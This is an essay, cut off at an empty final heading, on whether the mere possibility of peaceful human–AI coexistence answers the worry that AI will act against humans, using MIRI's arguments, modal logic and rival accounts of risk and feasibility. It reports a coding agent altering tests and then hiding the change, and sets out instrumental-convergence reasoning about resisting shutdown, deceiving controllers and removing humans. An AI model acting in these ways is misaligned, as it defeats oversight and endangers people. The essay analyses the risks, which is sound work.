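# Does the possibility of peaceful human–AI coexistence answer the worry that AI will act against human interests?

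## What is the argument, and which worries is it meant to answer?

Many AI researchers worry that systems far more capable than people will act against human interests, in the worst case by killing everyone. People often reply by describing a future in which humans and such systems live side by side and both gain. Coexistence, in this sense, is a lasting state in which both humans and powerful AI systems exist and humans are no worse off for it. Some people treat the mere possibility of that state as an answer to the worry. Others argue that it is likely, which requires much more support.

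Samuel Butler, an English writer, made an early version of this reply in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. Butler applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people were building their own successors. He expected that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". He thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because machines would need people to build, feed and repair them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a formal model of evolution to test Butler's conjecture that machines that depend on people will be good to them, and reach a conditional answer.

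Butler thought machines would depend completely on people until they could reproduce themselves. He considered that very remote, but he noticed that machines were already helping to make machines and that people had every reason to push this further. Despite the reassurance he offered, his letter ends by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. The tone is half joking, so it is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

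### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the modern version runs like this:

1. A future in which humans and powerful AI systems both persist and both do well is possible, in the sense that neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out.
2. So powerful AI need not act against human interests.
3. So the worry that it will act against them has its answer.

One coherent story is enough to support step 1, and published scenarios offer several. Step 2 follows from step 1 if "need not" means only that conflict isn't inevitable. Only step 3 needs defending. It follows if the worry was that conflict is inevitable. But if the worry was that conflict is probable, or just too likely to risk, the argument also needs a premise about how likely the good future is, which steps 1 and 2 don't provide.

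So a good deal depends on what people are worried about, and on why they expect trouble in the first place.

### Why anyone expects a clash

Much of the best-known case for worrying that AI will act against human interests comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI wants a halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Its case starts from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers or users do not want.

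Misalignment can arise because developers don't write a modern AI system's goals by hand. They write a learning algorithm that adjusts a large neural network until its outputs score well, and what scores well may differ from what the developers intended. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports a small example that Soares, MIRI's president, gave in a talk at Harvard. A coding agent told to fix a program that fails its tests will sometimes alter the tests instead. If the user objects, the agent apologises, then sometimes alters the tests again and hides the change better.

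In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and this gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led to healthy eating until people invented junk food. What humans pursue had always differed from what evolution selected for, but the difference stayed small until humans had the technology to widen it. Soares thinks this undercuts the reassurance people take from today's helpful chatbots. A system would behave helpfully in training whether it cared about the right things or about something odd that happens to overlap with them there, so we can't tell from its helpfulness which it cares about.

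That is a fair point about the evidence. But if good behaviour so far is weak evidence, the case for expecting AI to act against human interests has to rest more on odd failures and on the comparison with evolution, which is a single precedent from a rather different process. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long statement of the group's position posted in February 2025, itself grants that deep learning finds workable configurations far less randomly than natural selection does.

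On MIRI's account, scarcity turns a difference in goals into a conflict. A strange goal harms nobody by itself, and a system that cared only about proving theorems might live peacefully alongside people. But people need air, sunlight, water and land to stay alive, and the same matter and energy would help with almost any other project. A system indifferent to people could use up these resources without hating anyone, as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site. It might harm us even without taking anything from us directly, since MIRI also expects fast industrial growth to produce enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable.

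Another worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any long-term goal. More resources and influence make almost any such goal easier to reach, and a system that has been switched off can reach almost none. In MIRI's example, a system has the goal of moving a ball up a hill, and a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. A person who wants to shut the system down or retrain it to do something else is a bigger obstacle. Humans could also build a rival system with different goals, so a machine that could easily remove them would have some reason to do so.

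An AI could act against human interests without being stupid or malicious. *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky first published in 2022, opens by claiming that intelligence can in principle serve any compact goal, so getting smarter does not make a system nicer. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect the goals of powerful AI to conflict with ours because resources are scarce and because humans plan to control AI. The second reason concerns human behavior, and some of the coexistence proposals below try to remove it.

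### Four different worries

People who say they fear AI will turn on humanity can mean at least four things.

Some may mean that conflict is inevitable. The three steps refute this version, but it is hard to find anyone who holds it. Butler was certain that machines would become supreme, but supremacy doesn't have to involve conflict, and he expected the machines to treat humans kindly. The closest modern candidate is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title sounds like a prophecy. Soares rejected that reading at Harvard in March 2026. The Tech quotes him as saying that many people take the title to mean "we're doomed", but "The book title starts with 'If.'"

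He and MIRI do hold that present methods are likely to lead to disaster. In October 2025 he told Clearer Thinking that superhuman AI, built soon and with "anything remotely like modern methods", would be "a death sentence". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as "the default outcome" of building superhuman AI. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, makes the milder claim that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI, disaster is likely unless people take specific countermeasures. These are all claims about present methods or default outcomes, so a change of method or policy could make any of them moot.

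A larger group thinks only that the chance of conflict is too high to accept. Risk here means the probability of a stated harm within a stated time. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority. The statement contains no probability, so a signatory could think the chance is quite small. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. MIRI quotes both remarks, and only the 10% figure includes a time period. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, said in August 2023 that the probability of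 an extinction-level catastrophe was between 10% and 90%.

You can reject MIRI's confidence and still belong to this group. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, calls an AI takeover plausible but disputes the argument that it is more than 98% likely. Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare in December 2025, called its thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. These open questions won't reassure someone who would worry about a risk of even a few per cent. Cappelen and colleagues argue that to rule out any significant risk, an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident about how humanity will survive.

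The remaining worry is that humans will gradually lose out without any conflict. Kulveit and colleagues made this case in 2025. In Lo and Zhao's summary, they describe how growing reliance on AI may slowly erode human influence. Butler raised a version of this worry too, writing that people were becoming "more subservient" to machines day by day, and that more people were spending their lives tending them.

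Peace does not answer this worry, because the loss happens while humans and AI are at peace. The answer depends on the other half of the definition of coexistence, that humans are no worse off, and people disagree about what that requires. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their own destiny, from a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in private life. They count the loss of autonomy as an existential catastrophe and consider a mere loss of control less serious. Butler's domesticated humans have plainly lost control and have probably lost autonomy as well, yet he thought them better off. Anyone who offers a future like his as reassurance needs to explain why the benefits make those losses acceptable.

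### What the pessimists already grant

Even the most pessimistic writers in the field grant that a good future is possible, so establishing that possibility is not progress. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He asks the reader to imagine that we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. With it, he writes, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

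Yudkowsky's example of such an idea comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a component called a sigmoid, which is complicated and passes training signals badly through many layers. A much better replacement is simple: it outputs the larger of its input and zero. Researchers took decades to find, validate and spread it. Yudkowsky fears that humanity will attempt superintelligence with the equivalent of sigmoids, and that the first serious failure will leave nobody to try again. He does not claim that any of the difficulties he lists would defeat ordinary human science if it had a century and unlimited retries.

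He would accept a powerful system that did some world-changing piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claims that we are not on course to manage even that.

MIRI made the same concession in 2025. It expects that AI could "in principle" be built without the defects it describes, but calls this a long-term hope that is unrealistic for systems built soon. Soares's position that year also allows for this possibility, because it is conditional on modern methods. He also favours living alongside weaker AI, and in the Harvard talk he was happy to keep self-driving cars, medical research systems and chatbots.

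The two camps agree on step 1, but the pessimists deny that the good future is feasible on the current path. Feasible here means that someone could take steps from the present with a reasonable chance of getting there. Another description of humans and machines getting along, however vivid, will therefore not persuade the pessimists.

### Those who offer coexistence as reassurance

People do make this argument. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists many hopes its authors have heard, including that AI will value humans as trading partners or will leave us alone in a big universe. Its central replies are that a machine can almost always find a more efficient way to get what it wants than using people, and that it probably will not care about us at all.

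Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* comes closest to the bare three-step form. Its author asks whether a future in which AI consumes the Earth is possible, answers "Yes, I think it is", and then offers another possible future. The title's claim that everything will be fine is much stronger than these two possibilities can support. The author also expects something smarter to replace today's humanity eventually, and welcomes these successors as grandchildren. That is not coexistence in the sense of both parties lasting, though the author may consider it a good future.

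Other writers argue that peace would be likely if humans changed the rules. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects that some capable AI agents will be misaligned and will seek autonomy. He argues that trying to control them gives them a reason to deceive us, and that legal freedom would weaken that reason, since they "might openly negotiate with humans" for what they want. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them, so that the two sides can make many small trades that benefit both. They argue that because trade creates great value over time and violence destroys it, these rights would change each side's best strategy and encourage a peaceful equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. This is a stronger claim than that peace is possible, but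 it offers no reassurance about a world that does not adopt the reform. Goldstein also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*, so he evidently sees no tension between designing a peace and taking the danger seriously.

The boldest claim is that peace is likely as things stand. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and they grant that it is "not an impossibility" that it would cause human extinction, but they think this very unlikely. They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or habitat, and that none of these applies to current AI. AI does not compete with us for energy, chips and raw materials, they say, because we supply them. A superintelligence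 would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They conclude that mutual benefit is "a far more likely outcome than competition".

This is Butler's conjecture applied to data centres instead of steam engines. It has the right form to support step 3, because it is a claim about likelihood and comes with a mechanism. Like Butler's version, it holds only while machines depend on people. Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligence might decide humans were superfluous if mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and construction all ran without them. They expect full automation to take a long time, with robotics lagging well behind software, and they expect each major step to give people a chance to intervene. Their reassurance is therefore a forecast about how long machines will need us and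 whether we would act on the warning signs in time.

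## What does the possibility of coexistence prove about risk?

Philosophers often explain possibility in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. Something is possible if it happens in at least one of those worlds, and necessary if it happens in all of them. Logicians write ◇p for "p is possible" and □p for "p is necessary", so ◇p means the same as ¬□¬p, or "it is not necessary that p is false".

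Coexistence is possible if humans and powerful AI systems end up coexisting in at least one possible world. That possibility contradicts the claim that coexistence fails in every possible world, but no weaker claim. It doesn't even contradict the prediction that coexistence will fail, since many things that could happen don't.

Peaceful coexistence can be possible without being likely. If its probability is above zero, the chance that it fails is below 100%, but could still be 2%, 50% or 99.99%. When there are infinitely many possibilities, a possible outcome can even have a probability of zero. For example, a dart thrown at random could hit any exact point on a board, but the probability of its hitting any particular point is zero. Similarly, showing that a catastrophe is possible doesn't show that it is likely.

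### Which of the four worries it refutes

The claim that conflict is inevitable says that peace is impossible, so a single possible case of peace refutes it. But many claims that sound similar are conditional. Soares's "death sentence", for instance, is about building superhuman AI soon, with something like modern methods, so a counterexample has to be a world in which people do that and survive. Stories in which engineers spend a century learning how such systems work, or in which the machines are already well disposed to us at the start, are not counterexamples.

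People who think conflict is probable can accept that peaceful coexistence is possible without weakening their argument, as MIRI already does. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% still accepts a 10% chance of survival.

People who think only that the chance of conflict is too high to accept are comparing the probability of disaster with the highest probability they would tolerate, such as 1%. Knowing that coexistence is possible doesn't establish either number.

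A story of coexistence in the full sense, with humans no worse off, refutes the claim that growing reliance on AI must leave people worse off, but not the claim that it may or probably will. A story of peace alone has no bearing on this worry about gradual loss.

### What the proof is worth

Ruling out inevitability can still change the mind of someone who took inevitability seriously. Imagine a woman who worries about a disastrous clash with AI this century. She thinks there is a 30% chance that coexistence is impossible, in which case she considers the clash certain. If coexistence is possible, she puts the risk at 20%. Overall, then, her risk is

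0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 20% = 44%.

If someone then convinces her that coexistence is possible, the first term disappears and she is left with 20%, which is a large drop for a single argument.

Her neighbour also puts the risk at 20%, but he never doubted that coexistence was possible, so the same argument does not change his estimate.

More generally, let q be the probability someone gives to coexistence being impossible, and r the risk they see if it is possible. Proving that coexistence is possible lowers their estimate of the risk from q + (1 − q)r to r, a drop of q(1 − r). This drop is large only for someone who seriously doubts that coexistence is possible but is otherwise fairly optimistic.

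| Chance that coexistence is impossible | Risk if it is possible | Risk before the proof | Risk after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The bottom row is close to the view of MIRI's research leadership. The top row may describe some members of the public, particularly people whose picture of AI comes from films in which the machines always attack. A description of peaceful coexistence tells these people something new.

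The calculation assumes that the woman learns only that coexistence is possible, but actual stories tend to be less clear-cut. She may find one only half convincing, and if it cuts her 30% to 10%, her overall risk falls to 28%. A story may also show how peace would come about. She might reasonably lower her 20% too if peace seemed to follow from many different starting points, or raise it if the only coherent story anyone could find needed a long run of lucky accidents. In either case, she would be responding to evidence about how easily peace arises, not just to proof that it is possible.

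Proof that coexistence is possible also gives us a reason to look for ways to bring it about, however high the risk remains. If coexistence were impossible, we could avoid a clash only by never building the machines.

### Three meanings of "possible"

In ordinary speech, "can" and "must" have many meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* lists statements whose truth depends on practical obstacles, the rules of chess, the law, or the known facts about whether someone is innocent. Three meanings matter most for the argument about AI:

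- Something is possible given logic if its description contains no contradiction.
- Something is possible given the laws of nature if it breaks none of them.
- Something is possible given what we know if our knowledge doesn't rule it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* has the example that, given what we know about the weather, it might rain tomorrow.

Anything physically possible is also logically possible, but the reverse is false. A perpetual motion machine, for example, would break the laws of physics but involves no contradiction.

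Possibility given what we know doesn't fit neatly into this order. Someone who hasn't yet multiplied 317 by 429 might think the answer could be 135,893, but that is logically impossible, because the answer is 135,993. It was logically and physically possible for the Titanic to reach New York, but nobody who knows the history can say that perhaps it did.

So we need a reason to move from one kind of possibility to another. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner discuss this as the "navigation question" in their encyclopedia entry on how we come to know what is possible. In arguments about AI, it is easy to make the move without noticing. Someone might reason that because they can describe, without contradiction, humans and superintelligent machines living in peace, the two could live in peace, so for all we know they will, and therefore there is no particular reason to expect trouble.

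Each inference in that chain needs support. A consistent story can break the laws of nature. Suppose the machines' industry on Earth doubles in size every year for a century while people live comfortably nearby. That story contains no contradiction, but the waste heat would kill everyone long before the century ended.

We can rule out some things that the laws of nature allow. No law of physics prevents every government from scrapping its weapons tomorrow, but we know enough about governments to be sure that they won't. And even if we can't rule out peace between humans and AI, it may still be unlikely, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket can't rule out winning but will probably lose.

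People can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that nothing would stop humans and AI from getting along because they can't see what would. Failing to spot an obstacle doesn't show that none exists, since people who have never tried to build something often miss what makes it hard.

Given these distinctions, the possibility of peace refutes the claim that conflict is inevitable only if both claims use the same sense of "possible". If someone held that the laws of nature make conflict inevitable, a consistent story of peace would not refute them unless it also obeyed those laws. Even a peace that obeyed them might not be reachable from where we are now.

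### If risk means what could easily happen

The discussion so far has treated risk as probability. A defender of the three-step argument might reply that risk is something else, and that on the right account the possibility of peace does more to answer the worry about AI. This reply is worth considering because philosophers have proposed serious alternatives to the probability account.

In *Risk* (2015), Duncan Pritchard argues that the usual probabilistic account misses a kind of risk. On his modal account, a risk is high when the bad outcome could easily happen, even if it is unlikely. *The Philosophers' Magazine* illustrates the idea with the climber Alex Honnold, who could easily fall to his death although his expertise makes a fall unlikely.

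Pritchard's main examples involve a bomb that an evil scientist has hidden in a populated area. In one case, the bomb explodes only if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery, at odds of fourteen million to one. In another, it explodes only if three absurd events all happen: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates the same odds for this combination, but he considers the lottery bomb "clearly far more risky".

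To explain this judgment, he ranks possible worlds by how much would have to change in the actual world to reach them. The risk of an outcome depends on the closest world in which it occurs. The lottery bomb would explode if just a few coloured balls fell differently, so that world is very close, while a world with all three upsets is far away.

It is unclear how many people share his judgment. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, put the two cases to 105 people in the UK. Respondents tended to say they would rather face the bomb that depends on the upsets. But a majority judged the two risks equal, as the probabilistic account predicts, and only about a third thought the lottery bomb riskier.

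The preference may have other causes. Ebert and colleagues point out that a lottery result is easier to imagine than the three upsets, and that people may not believe the odds they are given. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 on a football result much like the one in the example. If all three upsets were that unlikely and independent, the odds against the explosion would be about 125 billion to one.

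If Pritchard is nevertheless right, the risk of conflict with AI depends on how close the nearest possible world with such a conflict is to ours. Showing that a peaceful world is possible doesn't make the conflict world any more distant. Both can be close, just as a world where a lottery ticket wins and a world where it loses can both be close. If peace were impossible, conflict would be certain once powerful AI existed, and the risk would be as high as it could be. Showing that peace is possible removes that certainty, but the risk may still be very high.

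On the modal account of risk, an optimist can show that the risk of conflict between humans and AI is low only by showing that conflict is absent from every world close to ours. This can be harder than showing that conflict is improbable, because a one-in-a-million disaster still counts as a high risk if only some small thing would have to go differently for it to happen. Someone who adopts the modal account to escape the worry about AI may therefore find the worry harder to answer.

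The modal account of risk rates an outcome as low risk if it would require a world very unlike today's, which perhaps includes a world in which AI has overthrown humanity. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a draft paper from 2023, treats this as an objection to the account. It argues that the account makes any radical change a low risk by definition, and that people who worry about AI would hardly accept this as a reason to think the risk is low.

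The objection may be too quick, because Pritchard measures how much must change to bring the event about, and a small change can have enormous effects, as when a false alarm starts a nuclear war. But if this reply works, the shortcut fails too, because we would have to know how little needs to go wrong before AI acts against us, which was the original dispute. And if the size of the transformation did count, a world where humans live peacefully beside superintelligent machines would also be remote.

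A deeper problem for the modal account is that anything that actually happens was at maximal risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. Ebert and colleagues give the example of someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia, who wonders whether the wall contains asbestos. The modal risk is as high as it can be if the wall contains asbestos and lower if it doesn't, but the person wants to know the risk because they don't know which is true.

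*Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) recounts what followed. Pritchard answered that the actual risk differs from a reasonable assessment of it, and that the person drilling can make a reasonable assessment from incomplete information. Martin Smith, one of Ebert's co-authors, replied that this doesn't help, because on the modal account a low risk of asbestos implies that there is no asbestos. So nobody can reasonably judge the risk low without being in a position to judge that the wall contains none.

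Smith's reply seems right to me­thodical readers of the account's own definition, and it carries over to AI.

We can judge the modal risk of conflict to be low only if we are already in a position to judge that there will be no conflict. Anyone in that position has stopped worrying, so the modal account doesn't help people who are still unsure.

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, add a simpler counterexample. Suppose you will lose a lot of money if a six-sided die lands on 1, and the same amount if a twelve-sided die lands on 1. Unknown to you, both will land on 1. Because both losses will actually happen, they are equally risky on the modal account, but the bet on the six-sided die is plainly riskier.

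### If risk means what would need no explaining

Ebert and colleagues propose another alternative, which they call the normic account. It ranks worlds by how normal they are, given the evidence, and the risk of an outcome depends on the most normal world in which it happens. An event is abnormal in their sense if it needs a special explanation. When someone says it isn't normal for the lights at home to flicker, they mean that something must be causing it, such as a fault in the wiring. Rare events don't always need a special explanation. For example, any six lottery numbers are very unlikely to come up, but they don't need one when they do.

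On this account, the lottery bomb is also riskier than the bomb that depends on the upsets. The account avoids the asbestos problem because abnormal things do happen, so a wall can contain asbestos even though the normic risk was low.

The account also supports a common way of reasoning about risk. Ebert and colleagues imagine reassuring someone who fears being late for a meeting. Only a breakdown or a traffic jam could make them late, and each is a low risk, so the risk of being late is low. Criminal courts seem to reason similarly when they convict because the prosecution has proved each element of the charge beyond reasonable doubt, without adding up the doubts. On the normic account this reasoning is valid, because the risk that at least one of several things happens is never higher than the highest of the separate risks.

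If risk is measured by probability, several outcomes can each be low-risk even though the risk that at least one will happen is not low. An optimist about AI might list ten ways in which peace could break down and argue that each is unlikely. If each has a 3% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 26%. Hirvelä and Paterson think the fact that small risks can add up to big ones counts against the normic account. In their example, a bet that loses if a die lands on 5 or 6 is riskier than one that loses only on a 6, but the normic account treats them as equally risky.

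Ebert and colleagues admit a related weakness. They change the lottery so that the six numbers are drawn from 1 to 99, which raises the odds against an explosion to roughly a billion to one. The winning numbers would need no more explanation than before, so the normic risk stays the same even though the bomb is far less likely to go off.

The possibility of peace does not lower the normic risk of conflict either. In Hirvelä and Paterson's example of a fair coin, heads and tails would both be perfectly normal, so both have the highest possible normic risk even though only one can happen. Similarly, peace and conflict between humans and AI might both be normal, in the sense that neither would need a special explanation.

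An argument that conflict would be strange would give us a reason to think the risk is lower. Richards and colleagues offer one based on dependence. MIRI's crabgrass comparison supports the opposite view, because it makes conflict look ordinary. The two sides can frame their disagreement in terms of normalcy, but they will still need their arguments about dependence and resources.

It is also hard to know what would be normal for a kind of system that nobody has built yet. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* points out that abnormal events may need no special explanation in abnormal situations, and that the account gives no clear way to rank explanations by how special they are.

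O'Sullivan and Mace are more favourable. They think normalcy is at the core of our concept of risk, because people can use it to make everyday decisions. Their example is a woman with no symptoms of heart disease deciding whether to run a marathon. Roughly 0.6 to 1.9 of every 100,000 runners suffer sudden cardiac death, but she would struggle to work out the figure for someone like her. She can see much more easily that her death would call for an explanation.

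A runner might sensibly decide this way because many people have run marathons, so she can tell what is normal. There is no comparable record of people living alongside machines that could overpower them.

Ebert and colleagues suggest that our ordinary idea of risk contains both a probabilistic and a normic notion, and they leave out the modal one. Ebert (2026), in a talk also called *Varieties of Risk*, still argues that the modal conception is ill-suited to what a notion of risk has to do. The 2023 draft goes further and recommends keeping only the probabilistic account for decisions. That seems the better choice for decisions about AI, because the probabilistic account can add up small dangers and doesn't require us to know the outcome in advance.

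### Counting every world

Hirvelä and Paterson try to combine closeness with probability. Their unified theory weights every possible world by its similarity to the actual one, and the weights add up to 1. The risk of an outcome is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens, so a single close world no longer determines the risk by itself.

In one of their illustrations, five worlds have similarity scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The scores add up to 3, so dividing each by 3 gives weights of about 0.33, 0.23, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.03. If someone believes that humans and AI come into conflict in all five worlds, the risk of conflict is 1. If they then learn that the least similar world is peaceful, the risk falls to about 0.97. If they learn instead that the two worlds that scored 0.7 are peaceful, it falls to about 0.53.

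On this theory, the possibility of peaceful coexistence lowers the risk, but only by the weight of the worlds in which it happens. An optimist who claims a large reduction has to show that peace occurs in many worlds, or in ones much like ours.

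## Is a peaceful future we can imagine one we can reach?

Optimists who claim that peace comes about in many worlds like ours usually describe one of those worlds. The description doesn't show that such a peace is possible, because people can imagine things that could never happen. Even if it is possible, it may be one of the many possible things that nobody can bring about from here.

### Can we tell what is possible by picturing it?

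Philosophers have long used imagination to judge what is possible. According to Stephen Yablo's influential account in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), you have reason to think something is possible if you can imagine a world in which it is true, which takes more than imagining the thing by itself. In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri give the example of a perfect being. Someone who wants to show that such a being could exist has to imagine a scenario that settles many other facts about it, such as whether it has a body.

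People can easily think they have imagined something when they haven't. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, anyone could have pictured a mathematician announcing a counterexample. They would have pictured only the announcement, because no counterexample is possible. For this reason, careful defenders of using imagination to judge what is possible don't rely on first impressions. They hold that something is possible if it would still seem conceivable after unlimited good reasoning, and nobody has reasoned that thoroughly about superintelligence.

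Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, accepts Yablo's requirement but thinks we often can't meet it. In *Modal Epistemology* (1998), he uses the example of transparent iron. Suppose you imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize. She thanks the people who supported her search for transparent iron and holds up a lump that looks like glass. Van Inwagen argues that you still haven't imagined a world with transparent iron, because nothing in the scene settles what the lump is made of. As *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains, the scientists could just as well be playing a joke or deceiving the public. To do better, you would have to imagine the iron's structure in the kind of detail physicists need to explain superconductivity.

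Stories of peace with AI often resemble that ceremony. A superintelligent system negotiates politely, keeps its agreements and cures diseases, and people live well for decades. But a system that was waiting for a chance to act against us could behave in the same way. Soares's point about today's chatbots also applies to imagined systems. To imagine a superintelligence that really is peaceful, you would have to imagine what its goals are, how its training produced them, and why they don't change once it no longer needs us. Nobody can yet do this in much detail. A storyteller who stipulates that the peace lasts forever is assuming what is in dispute.

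Van Inwagen accepts everyday judgments about what is possible, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left of where it is, or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. But he thinks philosophers who trust their imagination about remote matters are like people in prescientific times, who judged nearby distances well and so felt sure how far away the stars were. He also thinks they mistake the absence of a contradiction for proof of a possibility. Similarly, if a map correctly labels some islands "uninhabitable", but not necessarily all such islands, an island without the label may still be uninhabitable.

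Other philosophers disagree about how far these doubts reach. *Modal epistemology made concrete*, a defence of Yablo, objects that van Inwagen's argument would also undermine everyday claims about possibility, since presumably nobody who pictures the table two feet to the left imagines its molecules. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri question the assumption that every possibility belongs to a complete possible world, because it is far from obvious that such worlds exist. But they defend a weaker thesis that still supports van Inwagen's warning about arguments from possibility. Hawke (2011) defends van Inwagen's view in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*.

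This dispute may not matter much for the bare claim that humans and powerful AI could coexist. Van Inwagen accepts inferences from what is actual to what is possible, and the actual world contains minds that are kind to weaker ones. That is better evidence than a mental picture, though not proof about superintelligence, and MIRI grants the possibility anyway. His doubts matter more for specific claims, such as the claim that a system far more capable than us, built with today's methods, would stay at peace with us for centuries. We have no experience of anything much like that, so we learn little from picturing it, and equally little from picturing such a system killing everyone.

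### From possible to feasible

Suppose peace is possible. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could bring it about. They make this precise with two tests, which Hamlin quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017).

One test of feasibility is pass or fail, and an outcome passes only if no hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, prevents the agent from bringing it about. Another test measures degrees of feasibility by how likely the agent is to bring the outcome about *if they try*. That likelihood depends on soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, which people can sometimes change.

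Feasibility can also change over time. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, gives the example of a person who knows no Portuguese. She can't speak it fluently today, but she may be able to later if she studies. MIRI takes a similar view of safe superintelligence.

On this account, an outcome is feasible only if some agent could produce it. The sun may rise tomorrow, as Silva notes, but this isn't "feasible", because nobody makes it rise. We might well survive if we had Yudkowsky's textbook from the future, but that outcome isn't feasible either, because nobody can obtain the book.

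Silva counts a company or a state as an agent because its members coordinate, but not a mere collection of people. So anyone who says that "humanity" could slow down or make peace with its machines needs to name the governments or companies that would act, and say what they would do. The choice of agent matters because some can produce the same outcome much more easily than others. In Silva's example, a US senator who wants a healthcare bill to pass can vote for it, whereas campaigners have to change the minds of voters and politicians. Likewise, the head of a leading AI company can delay a release, but most people who worry about that release can't.

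The phrase "given that they try" also means that something can be feasible but unlikely. Suppose a group of governments would have an 80% chance of securing a lasting peace if they tried, and a 10% chance if they didn't. If there is only a one in four chance that they try, the overall probability of peace is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%.

Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects that a definition of this kind ignores whatever stops people from trying. This omission is serious for AI, where competition may be the main thing that stops developers from slowing down. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith can answer part of the objection, since they exclude only the agent's own motives and count other people's as a constraint on what the agent can do. So a company that would slow down if its rivals did can point to a real obstacle. But if every company says this, they could remove the obstacle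 by acting together, and the question is whether anyone can get them to cooperate.

Hamlin adds that several actions may each be feasible even though nobody can do them all. A developer might be able to spend two years checking a new system before releasing it, and might be able to stay ahead of less careful rivals, but probably can't do both. A future that depends on both is then infeasible, even if each part looks reasonable by itself. Replying to a similar point from Wiens, Silva argues that we can judge one goal at a time and leave combinations for later. To show that you could bake a cake next Sunday, you don't have to show that you could also cook every other dish you like. That seems right for a single goal, but a peaceful future with AI is already a combination of many things, so we have to ask now whether they are feasible together.

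In *Compass Points*, the Marxist sociologist Wright (2006) proposes another way to judge distant futures. He asks whether an alternative to capitalism is desirable, viable and achievable. A viable alternative would keep producing the intended benefits if people put it into practice. An achievable one can also be reached by some strategy that starts from actual conditions. His example of an alternative that was not viable is central planning, which socialists wanted but whose unintended effects defeated its purpose. A settlement between humans and AI could fail in the same way, by giving one side growing reasons to abandon it.

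Wright points out that viability can depend on circumstances. A generous basic income might work in a country with a strong work ethic and sense of collective obligation, but fail in a more individualistic one. Likewise, the peace that Richards and colleagues expect is viable only while machines need people.

Wright also offers a good reason to describe hopeful futures before anyone knows how to reach them. Social limits, unlike physical ones such as the speed of light, depend partly on what people believe about them, because people won't work for an alternative they think is hopeless. A convincing account of peace with AI could make peace more achievable by persuading governments to negotiate or companies to cooperate. But it can't change technical facts, such as whether a training method gives a system dangerous goals.

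### What four published futures assume

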